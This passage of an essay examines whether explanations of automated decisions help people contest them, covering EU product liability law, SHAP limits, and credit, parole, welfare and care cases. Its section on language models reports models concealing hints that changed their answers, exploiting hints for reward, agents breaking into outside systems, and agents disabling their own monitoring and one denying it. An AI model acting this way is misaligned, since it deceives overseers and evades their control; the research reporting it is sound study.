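Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that careful design can't rule out bias, because its causes often lie in society and not in the code. In the example, the cause might be low wages or the credit bureau's mix-ups. Inspecting the lender's formula wouldn't reveal either, so someone still has to check the results.

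### Paying for harm without giving reasons

Strict liability goes further, because the court need not ask how the company reached its decision. European manufacturers have faced strict liability for defective products since a directive of 1985, and the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces those rules. It covers products that companies first put on the market on or after 9 December 2026. (The text originally said "after 9 December", which left products launched on that day under neither directive. A correction in May 2026 changed it to "after 8 December".)

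The new directive expressly counts software as a product. The manufacturer is whoever develops the product or sells it under their own name, and a recital adds that this includes developers of AI systems. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. A company can't use its terms and conditions to escape liability to an injured person.

Suppose a man with diabetes uses an app that reads his glucose sensor and recommends insulin doses. One night it recommends three times his usual dose. He takes it, his blood sugar falls sharply, and he suffers a lasting injury. To hold the company behind the app liable, he has to prove that he was injured, that the app was defective and that the defect caused the injury. He does not have to prove that the company was careless. The app is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires.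 The court must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, connected products and whether the app can keep learning after its release.

He may have no idea what went wrong inside the app. Under Article 9, once he has presented enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it has, such as logs and test results. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. Article 10 then lets the court presume some of what he would otherwise have to prove:

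| What happens in the case | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | The app was defective |
| The patient shows that the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | The app was defective |
| The patient shows that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the injury | The app was defective |
| The patient establishes a defect, and the injury is typical of it | The defect caused the injury |
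| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, and the patient shows that a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The company may rebut any of these presumptions. It may also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge at the time, though member states can restrict this defence. It can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was a software update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, within its control.

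These rules handle fairly well the two conditions for which the Harvard working group recommended explanation. If the company trained its app to keep average blood sugar near a target and gave no special priority to dangerous lows, the patient doesn't have to discover this, because the court judges the app by the safety people can expect, not by the company's goal. A hospital's computer might also send the app another patient's weight. If a safe app would have flagged a weight that doubled overnight, the company is liable, and it can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the hospital. But a court may reduce the award if the patient carelessly typed in the wrong weight himself.

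But the court still needs a standard for calling the app defective. Suppose it makes a dangerous recommendation once in 100,000 nights, while patients who calculate their own doses make dangerous mistakes twice as often. A better rival product does not by itself make the app defective, and the directive sets no tolerable error rate. "The safety that people have a right to expect" is an incompletely specified objective, and strict liability leaves a judge to specify it after somebody has been hurt.

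### Losses that the new rules leave out

The refused loan applicant can't recover the cost of the refusal under the directive. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. It also covers financial losses that result from such damage, but not those that occur without it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures somebody, but not if it only loses the customer's money.

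A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have helped some of these people. It dealt with claims based on fault, which can cover financial loss where national law allows it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have reduced the evidence claimants needed, let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presumed causation. In February 2025 the Commission said it expected to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The American vice-president had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The Commission made the withdrawal official that October in *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025).

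The argument resumed in 2026, after AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during testing. In an October debate in the European Parliament, Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules. Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed national governments for the failure of the old proposal and pointed to the AI Act and the product liability rules, as Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, had already objected that fines punish companies without compensating victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation. The centre-right's Arba Kokalari replied that Europe already had a full rulebook, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Stanciuc adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework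 for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. A company damaged by such an attack could not claim compensation under the new product liability rules, which cover only losses suffered by natural persons.

Even injured people will not have the same protection everywhere on 9 December, because each country has to write the directive into its own law. In August 2026, LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) listed Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having gone further than publishing bills. In September, the Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) counted twelve countries with draft laws and seven at an earlier stage. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* found no known public progress in the remaining five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain). Germany has since finished its law, which applies from 9 December, according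 to Hesse's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

National laws may also differ from one another. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that draft laws differed on the defence for undiscoverable defects, compensation for non-material harm and the scope of disclosure, and warned that claimants might seek out the most favourable courts.

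### Explanation as the company's defence

Under the old rules, the diabetic patient might have lost because he couldn't explain how the app failed. If a presumption applies, the company has to rebut it, and may want an explanation to do so. It could rerun the app on that night's data with the patient's correct weight and show that the app would have recommended the usual dose. That might prove that the injury came from his typing error and not from a defect.

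Most explanations would help the company less. "The app raised the dose because the glucose reading was high" only describes what happened. To rebut a presumption of defect, the company has to show that the app was as safe as people could expect, and test results may do this better than an explanation of one recommendation. A faithful explanation could even prove the patient's case, for instance by showing that the app ignored dangerously low readings.

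An explanation could also help the company before it has to rebut anything. The presumption for excessively difficult cases depends partly on the app's complexity. If the company produces a clear list of factors behind the dose, it can argue that the patient no longer faces excessive difficulty and should prove his case in the ordinary way. A court should be wary of this argument because the company chooses the explanation method. SHAP and similar methods can give opposite signs to the same factor depending on the starting point, as happened with the loan applicant's income. The patient will need an expert who can check the explanation against the app's behaviour.

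He also has to show that a defect or causal link is likely before that presumption applies. How much the presumption helps him may depend on where he sues. Some courts normally demand something close to certainty, so having to show only that a defect or link is likely makes his case much easier. In Ireland, where a claimant normally has to show only that something is more likely than not, the presumption may help very little.

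The presumption for withheld evidence is simpler, and Chambers' *Defective by Design* describes it as a powerful incentive for manufacturers to cooperate. The European Union's text also lets a court require a party to present its evidence in an easily understandable way, if the cost and effort are proportionate. A company that handed over millions of model weights might therefore still have to explain them. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence the company has. If it kept no logs and didn't archive the version of the app that recommended the dose, the patient may have to use his own medical records and other users' accidents to show that a defect was likely.

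## Are explanations true to the models they explain?

The patient's expert would be testing faithfulness, the first question on which the four positions disagree. The Harvard working group thought testers could measure faithfulness and regulators could require a sufficient level of it. Rudin replied that an explanation simpler than its model must be wrong somewhere. The evidence since then varies a good deal by kind of explanation.

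### Checking an explanation against the model

Testers usually can't compare an explanation with the model's true reasons because nobody has a list of them, as *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) notes. They can instead test what follows from the explanation, as the working group proposed. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) judges explanations this way, by whether they help somebody predict how the model will respond to altered inputs.

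*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it mentions every factor that changed the decision and no others. A lender that listed every item on the application form in every refusal letter would never omit the decisive one, but its letters would fail this test because they would also list items that made no difference.

Counterfactuals are the easiest explanations to check. Running the model once with no missed payments shows whether "We would have approved you with no missed payments" is true. Feature attributions are much harder to check. If SHAP gives the missed payment a contribution of −16, it isn't obvious how the model's output should change when somebody changes the record.

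### What a SHAP value leaves open

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that someone who sees only a feature's attribution from SHAP or a similar method may do no better than guessing how the model would respond if that feature changed. The proof covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. It is linear if, when a model simply adds up separate effects, each feature gets the contribution it would get on its own. Completeness, which the proof relies on, is close to one of the conditions that Lundberg and Lee used to single out Shapley values as the basis for SHAP.

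Suppose, for example, that the score depends only on income and the reference group is two past applicants with incomes of 20 and 60.

| Income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (past applicant) | 50 | 50 |
| 32 | 34 | 42 |
| 36 (the refused applicant) | 38 | 38 |
| 40 | 42 | 34 |
| 60 (past applicant) | 72 | 72 |

With a single input, the SHAP value is the applicant's score minus the reference group's average. Her score is 38 and the average is 61 under both models, so her income has a SHAP value of −23 in each. But a small pay rise would help her under model A and hurt her under model B. The SHAP value can also change when the scores for incomes near hers stay the same. If model A gave the person earning 60 a score of 26 instead of 72, the average would fall to 38 and her SHAP value would become zero.

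The theorem generalises this. Suppose a reader has some rule for deciding, from the attribution alone, whether the score rises or falls with income. Then

chance of recognising a rising model + chance of recognising a falling model ≤ 1

where each chance is for the model on which her rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½, so no rule beats the coin.

The result applies only to families of models flexible enough to contain pairs like A and B. Neural networks are flexible enough, but linear formulas like the lender's original one are not, and SHAP describes those correctly. It is also a worst-case result, and ordinary training might seldom produce anything like model B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval, and compared the attributions with how the model's output changed when they varied one feature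 at a time. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another complete and linear method, performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that look only at nearby cases did much better on some of the tabular datasets, though nobody could have known in advance which ones. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing.

They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model. If the output can change only gradually, ten queries are enough to detect a modest effect of a single input more than nine times out of ten. For ten inputs that vary together, they estimate that about 20,000 queries are needed. Stewart's proposed allowance of 50 queries would therefore let an applicant test a suspicion about one fact, but not explore a complicated model.

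### When the methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. For news articles, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs when both used the same large regions of the image.

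Of 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 had encountered conflicting explanations at work. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate online study, people were asked how they resolve these conflicts. The paper's headline figure, that 86% use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do, comes from just 14 people. Seven had a personal rule, such as using a favourite method; five had no answer; and two would try to measure faithfulness.

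The same study showed 25 participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Intuition is a poor basis for this choice if the purpose is to discover whether a model is doing something unexpected.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being unfaithful to the model. LIME estimates how the score changes near the applicant, while SHAP compares her with a reference group, so both can be right, just as +18 and −7 were both correct figures for her income. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. Data scientists would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but methods can agree and still mislead.

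### When the explainer has something to lose

A developer debugging her own model wants the most informative explanation available, but a bank that has refused a customer may prefer an explanation the customer can't use against it. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that computer scientists mostly design explanations for situations like the developer's, while the law mostly requires them in situations like the bank's.

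The bank chooses the model, the explanation method, the method's settings and, for SHAP, the reference group. All of these choices affect the explanation. Bordt and colleagues argue that for a complicated model there is no uniquely true reason against which a judge could check an explanation. They found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant in the German credit data. On diabetes data, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from those of a model trained on random labels. An examiner who saw only the explanations might not notice that the second model had learned nothing.

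All 100 counterfactuals may be accurate, but the bank can still choose which one to give the refused applicant. It can say that an income of 60 would have been enough and never mention the missed payment, and that explanation would pass any test of faithfulness. Researchers have also shown that a provider can make explanations conceal a factor that the model uses.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner needs to query the model to check even the basic consistency of an explanation, and that if she can query it, she should ignore the explanation and test the decisions. This is good advice for a regulator with her own staff and data, but less helpful to an applicant who can make only a few queries and doesn't know which of her details might be wrong. In 2026, Freiesleben and colleagues still cited the conflict of interest as one reason research on contestation has lagged, since decision-makers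 gain little by giving people evidence to use against them.

### Language models that write their own reasons

Researchers usually test a language model's written reasoning by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for instance that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably caused the switch, so they check whether the reasoning mentions it.

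In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested whether models' reasoning mentions hints that change their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When further training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

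Those models are now old. Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models and collected 10,276 switched answers. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently better. The overall rate is not directly comparable with the 25% found a year earlier, because Young's hints were more explicit. DeepSeek-R1, which was in both studies, rose from 39% to 74.8%, but Young also used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the provider may have updated the model between the studies.

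The definition of faithfulness affects the result. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. The first was a keyword search. The second used the same search, then passed the cases it missed to a panel of three language models. The third asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the answer depended on the hint.

| Hint | Keyword search | Search, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
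|---|---|---|---|
| A professor favours this answer | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| You chose this answer before | 67.9% | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 59.8% | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 79.8% | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Answer key obtained without permission | 87.7% | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All cases | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

In the professor's row, models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half the cases Claude did not think they had presented the professor's view as a reason for the answer. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the panel method and seventh under Claude's. If a vendor told a court that its system's reasoning was "90% faithful", the court would learn very little unless it also knew the scoring method.

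Young also searched separately for keywords in the reasoning and in the final answer that a user sees. The hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised, but they may simply be giving short answers to multiple-choice questions. Whatever the cause, the gap would matter to a refused applicant, who would probably receive only the answer.

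Some researchers think these tests are unfair. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that the usual tests don't suit language models, partly because small changes of wording can affect the models' performance for irrelevant reasons. In law, though, an omission may be what counts, even if nothing stated is false. If the applicant's race had changed the answer and the reasoning discussed only her income, the accuracy of its statements about her income would do little to reassure a court.

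It is also possible to ask which parts of the reasoning affected the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had small models solve mathematics problems, stopped them after each step, and let them finish 50 times from that point. The importance of a step is then

(chance of reaching the final answer with the step) − (chance without it)

In one solution, two steps began with the model writing that it might have made a mistake. The first did not change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. Capable language models that read the solutions could identify the important steps better than a simple baseline, but far less well than the measurements allowed. Training a model to identify these steps helped a lot with wrong solutions and much less with correct ones.

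Du and colleagues found that fewer reasoning steps mattered in easier problems, where the models often seemed headed for the right answer before writing anything. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning to see whether the rest of the text follows them, and also finds that the role of the reasoning depends on the task's difficulty. These studies did not test loan decisions, but if lending is similar, the file notes on routine applications would be the least reliable guide to what decided them.

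An AI system can give a false account of its actions as well as its reasons. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of the agents later denied what it had done.

### Testing one decision at a time

Defenders of explanation can reply that people explain their own decisions no more accurately, yet courts accept their reasons. A loan officer may sincerely attribute a refusal to a missed payment when the applicant's accent put him off. Bordt and colleagues answer that we expect witnesses to tell the truth, and that a person who has to keep explaining herself loses trust if her explanations turn out to be false. This only partly answers the objection, because a bank that sends thousands of refusal letters also risks its reputation if its explanations are false.

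A better reason to treat the two differently is that, if the lender has kept the version of the model it used, someone can rerun the decision with one detail about the applicant changed. Nobody can do this with a loan officer to test, for example, whether the applicant's accent affected his decision.

Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of experiment for language models. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts. To test whether the labels "max" and "min" caused the error, an investigating program renamed them "a" and "b", and the error occurred only once in 30 attempts. A full investigation costs a dollar or two. The measured effect of each change is reliable, but Karvonen and colleagues don't treat the resulting explanations as established because many are probably incomplete.

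They then used the results to test other explanations. A language model had to predict whether a given change to the prompt would alter the behaviour, using either the conversation alone or the conversation and one of three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their descriptions usually covered both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them as cause and effect. SHAP, an older method, failed much the same test on older models in 2022.

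Karvonen and colleagues found that models could be trained to predict their own behaviour about as well as a stronger outside model could. But a different model trained on the same records predicted that behaviour just as well, and the researchers found no sign that a model has inside knowledge of why it acts. A lender that asks its language model why it refused an applicant therefore has no good reason to treat the answer as first-hand testimony.

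These experiments covered behaviour with a fairly clean cause, and the tools may do better elsewhere. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to spot unfaithful reasoning from a word-by-word account of the model's internal computation, and report that it also works on other datasets and models. The two results are compatible because flagging suspicious reasoning is a different task from predicting the effect of a change. A regulator might use such a detector to decide which cases to rerun.

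Case-by-case testing only partly restores the value of explanations. Once a tester has removed the missed payment and seen the refusal turn into an approval, she doesn't need an explanation to know whether it mattered. An explanation can still suggest what to test, but Karvonen and colleagues doubt that tools for examining a model's internals add much even there. They reviewed four published cases in which such a tool had pointed researchers to a cause, and judged that a language model could have guessed each cause from a description of the behaviour. The refused applicant is in a harder position, because she can't guess that the cause was a debt she has never heard of.

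A trial on a working system could settle most of this disagreement. A lender would choose the explanations for a few thousand real refusals, knowing that the explanations might be used against it. Independent testers would then rerun every case and count how often the explanation omitted a fact that had changed the decision, and how often it cited one that had not. A second group of examiners would get no explanations, only the applicants' files and a fixed number of queries to the system. If the explanations seldom failed in either way, and examiners who had them found the decisive facts more often than those with queries alone, the working group would be right about faithfulness. If the examiners with queries alone did just as well, Bordt and colleagues would be right.

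## Do explanations reveal wrong inputs?

Even a faithful explanation can rest on a false fact, such as the stranger's debt in the refused applicant's file. The Harvard working group recommended explanations partly for cases like hers, but how much an explanation helps depends on how specific it is. If the lender tells her only that she scored 38, she has no reason to suspect a mistake. If the lender cites her "credit history", she may assume she hasn't borrowed for long enough. But if the lender tells her that she missed a payment to a furniture shop in March, and she has never shopped there, she will know the debt isn't hers.

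In 2011, a car salesman in California told Sergio Ramirez that the dealership wouldn't sell him a car because his name was on a terrorist list. The credit bureau TransUnion had put an alert on his credit report after comparing only his first and last names with a government list, as the Supreme Court recounts in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). When Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, the copy it sent left out the alert, and the company told him about it in a separate letter a day later. Ramirez learned of the error from the salesman's explanation and couldn't have found it in that copy of the file.

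Freiesleben and colleagues point out that a loan applicant typically knows only the facts she entered herself. The bank takes other facts from its own databases or from sources such as court records.

### One answer on a questionnaire

Glenn Rodríguez had spent 26 years in prison in New York, the last ten without a disciplinary infraction, when a parole board turned him down in July 2016, citing his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct". He couldn't tell from that phrase what had raised the score, but he worked it out. In *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017), Rebecca Wexler, one of the lawyers he later wrote to, describes how. A member of the prison staff had answered "yes" instead of "no" to question 19 of the COMPAS questionnaire, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?"

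Rodríguez could see the wrong answer but couldn't tell whether it had affected his score, because the company kept the weights secret. So he asked other prisoners to show him their results. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Then staff reassessed another prisoner and changed only his answer to question 19, from "yes" to "no", and his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. Rodríguez had improvised a form of what-if access by using other people's assessments as altered versions of his own.

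The board's explanation helped Rodríguez a little by pointing him to the misconduct score. He needed the questionnaire to find the error and the comparisons to show that it probably mattered. The score that fell from 8 to 1 was another man's, and because the formula was secret, nobody could be sure that Rodríguez's would fall as far. Still, that drop was a very good reason to run his assessment again.

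In September the staff member responsible for his assessment agreed in writing that the answer should change. Nobody changed it, even after he filed a formal grievance. He went back to the board in January 2017 with the same score, and the commissioners released him anyway, noting that he was 16 when he committed his crime.

Question 19 also asks for an opinion, which is harder to prove wrong than a date or a debt. Rodríguez could point to his clean record, and he found that assessors had answered "no" for some prisoners who had recently been violent. If his record had been less clean, he might have had to argue at length about what counts as "notable".

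### Mistakes in other people's data

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers with a statistical model called EVAAS. The software company SAS compared the progress of each teacher's students on standardised tests with the state average, then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. A teacher who scored −1.99 was rated "below" average, while one who scored −2.01 was rated "well below". The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

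Teachers received a general description of the method, guidance on reading their reports and a list of the students linked to them. Judge Stephen Smith found in the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017) that teachers couldn't use any of this to check their scores. Their own expert had far more access to the computer code and still couldn't reproduce the scores. The district admitted that it didn't check the scores either.

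Even a full list of her own data would not have let a teacher check her score, because it depended on everybody else's. The district told teachers that if it changed the information for one of them, it would have to pay to rerun the whole analysis, which might change all the other teachers' reports. A teacher could therefore receive an accurate explanation that her students had progressed less than average and have no way to discover that the average was wrong.

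Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers couldn't have them tested again. An appeals court held that they had a right to a retest, and that a description of the laboratory's methods did not replace it. Smith thought the teachers' case was stronger in one respect, because a second laboratory can verify a drug test if it has the sample, while nobody outside SAS could verify an EVAAS score.

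The judge did not find that any particular score was wrong, and his ruling let the teachers' claim continue without finally deciding it. The district settled in October 2017. It agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores they could not independently test or challenge, according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement from the teachers' union AFT.

### Figures that nobody ever recorded

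Australia's Robodebt scheme derived false inputs from true ones. From 2015 the government compared the income people had reported while on benefits with the annual income in their tax records. If it did not know when they had earned the money, it often divided the annual figure evenly among the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits and correctly reported no income. Averaging would assign her A$1,000 of income for each fortnight she was on benefits.

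| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights, on benefits | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 each | Nothing | A$26,000 |
| What the scheme assumed | A$1,000 each | A$1,000 each | A$26,000 |

She did nothing wrong, but she appears to have hidden A$13,000. If an official shows her the tax office's figure and asks whether it is right, she will truthfully say yes. To see the mistake, she has to know that the scheme spread the money evenly.

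The averaging method was public knowledge by April 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman described it in a report. The government kept relying on it until November 2019, when it conceded in the Federal Court case *Amato v Commonwealth* that it had no valid basis for the debt in question. By then it had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. The Royal Commission into the scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had warned against the method in 2014, before the scheme began. An explanation of the method showed people what to argue, but they needed payslips, sometimes from years earlier, to disprove their own debts.

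Michigan did something similar with unemployment benefits from October 2013 to August 2015, when its MiDAS system could find people guilty of fraud without any official taking part. *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals decision that took the claimants' allegations as true, describes how the system spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, so someone who had worked for only part of it seemed to have lied about the rest. The agency sent these people a questionnaire asking whether they had intended to mislead it, and gave them ten days to reply, but did not tell them why it suspected them.

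A state review of 22,427 fully automated fraud findings concluded that 93% were wrong. A later review of about 40,000 put the figure at 85%, compared with 44% for cases involving staff. These rates don't measure how often the inputs were wrong, and some of the people accused had probably made honest mistakes on their forms. Still, a specific explanation could have saved many of them a lot of trouble. If the agency had told a claimant that she had hidden $400 in the first week of May, she could have replied that she didn't start work until June.

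### Disability care in Arkansas and Idaho

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. A nurse answered questions about each person's condition, and the program used some of the answers to sort people into groups with fixed hours. One woman with cerebral palsy went from 56 hours a week to 32.

The Verge reported in 2018 that one assessor had recorded that an amputee had no foot problems because the foot was missing. The patient could have spotted that error by reading the assessor's answers, but reading them would not have revealed other errors. The software company had installed a version of the algorithm that failed to account for diabetes, and a separate coding mistake about cerebral palsy gave hundreds of people the wrong number of care hours, usually too few. A patient who checked every answer on her form and found no mistakes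 could still have lost care that the algorithm's own rules entitled her to.

These faults emerged after Legal Aid of Arkansas sued the state. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld an order against the system because officials had not given the public proper notice of the new method, not because of the faults.

Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When the budgets fell, the state's letters did not adequately explain why, and the state initially treated the formula as a trade secret. A lawsuit forced it to disclose that it had discarded about two-thirds of its historical records as incomplete or implausible and built the formula from the small remainder. In that case, *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge held that the resulting budgets were arbitrary and violated due process. An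 explanation of one person's budget would not have revealed the problem with the records, even if every fact about that person was correct, because the bad records belonged to other people.

### A right to see and dispute the file

American credit law deals with wrong inputs more directly. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, people can see what a credit bureau holds about them and dispute it free of charge. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. A lender that refuses somebody because of a credit report must tell her which bureau supplied it, and that the bureau didn't make the decision and can't give her the reasons. She can then challenge a stranger's debt listed in her file by mistake, without knowing anything about the lender's formula.

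In a study it sent to Congress in 2012, the Federal Trade Commission measured how often such errors occur. Its researchers helped 1,001 people review their credit reports from the three main bureaus and dispute apparent errors that might affect their credit.

| Outcome | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed a potentially important error | 262 | 26% |
| Got at least one report changed | 206 | 21% |
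| Saw a credit score change | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk category | 52 | 5% |

The 5% is the most relevant figure because moving between risk categories can change whether someone gets a loan or what it costs. The participants found these errors without an explanation of any lending decision, but they had an expert's help. Most refused applicants have no such help and would probably find fewer errors. However, the study could not count errors that the participants overlooked or that the bureaus wrongly refused to correct.

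Finding a mistake in a credit report doesn't guarantee that the credit bureau will fix it. One woman alleges that three bureaus kept reporting a growing debt after her card issuer had credited back the late fees and interest, and that they failed to reinvestigate properly. A court in Illinois let her case go ahead, according to Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026). Orrick (2025) reports that another court allowed a claim by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that a credit bureau had improperly put accounts back into people's reports. The court dismissed other claims because the regulator had not shown that the practices led to inaccurate reporting or prevented accurate answers to disputes.

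People also cannot use this right to catch errors that arise after the data leaves the file. For three weeks in spring 2022, Equifax sent lenders some credit scores that were wrong by 20 points or more, according to the law firm Duane Morris. Equifax said the underlying credit reports were unaffected. If so, an applicant who checked her report would have found nothing to dispute. Even when a bureau corrects an error, the Act does not require the lender to reconsider its refusal.

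### Are AI hiring scores credit reports?

Two job applicants, Kistler and Bhaumik, are trying to extend the same right to AI hiring tools. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, filed in January 2026, alleges that the software company Eightfold AI collects information about applicants from employers and online sources and scores them from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". They say that applicants can't see or correct the outside data, and that employers often discard low-scoring applications before anyone reads them.

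The Act also covers reports on a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics that employers use in hiring, if they come from a business that regularly assembles or evaluates such information for others. The complaint cites 2024 guidance in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a company selling hiring scores could count as such a business if it used data from sources other than the employer receiving the report. The Bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025, so the applicants have to rely on the statute itself.

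The case moved to federal court in California, where Eightfold asked the judge to dismiss it. The company argued that it makes software for employers' internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In July it added that it does not compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). National Law Review raises another possible obstacle to the suit, an exemption for information that comes only from a company's own dealings with the person.

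If the applicants win, people should be able to correct a wrong job title or a degree that belongs to somebody else. But Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) notes that Eightfold's software also allegedly labels people "team player" or "introvert". Applicants have no document that would disprove such a label. To dispute it, they would need to know what the software inferred it from, which requires an explanation of the model as well as access to data.

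### Whether data or explanation did the work

Critics of explanation can cite much of this evidence. Rodríguez needed the questionnaire, Robodebt's victims needed payslips, and the Federal Trade Commission's participants found errors just by reading their files. Freiesleben and colleagues' theorem on wrong facts also assumes that the applicant can already prove her true details, and an explanation can't supply that proof.

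But access to data alone would not have been enough in several of the cases. Australians could check their annual income, and Arkansas patients the nurse's answers, and find them correct. They needed an explanation of what the program did with those facts, and a description of its general method would have served them better than a list of the main factors in their own case. Access to data is most useful when the false value is already in the record, but when a program derives a false value from true ones, somebody has to examine the processing.

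In Stewart's figures from the 168 legal cases, claimants with access to evidence won 94% of the time, both when they had received detailed explanations and when they had received none. The four claimants who had detailed explanations but no access to evidence all lost. These figures seem to favour access over explanations, but Stewart does not claim that access caused the wins, and sometimes had to infer whether claimants had access from the claims themselves. In borderline cases, claimants who could make a specific, testable claim about the system counted as having partial access, and those with only a general complaint counted as having none. People with stronger cases were therefore more likely to count as having access. The category also combines access to personal data with access to the system's logic, so the figures can't show which of the two helped.

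A better test would repeat the Federal Trade Commission's study with people whom a lender had just refused. Researchers would first compare each file with bank and employer records, then rerun the lender's model to find out which errors had changed a decision. They would give some applicants the lender's main reasons, some a copy of their file, and others a copy with the decisive entries marked. If people with marked files corrected many more errors than people with plain ones, the explanation would be helping them beyond what access to the file does. The study would also need to include cases like those in Arkansas, where the record was right and the program mishandled it, because testing only false records would make access to the file look more useful than it is.

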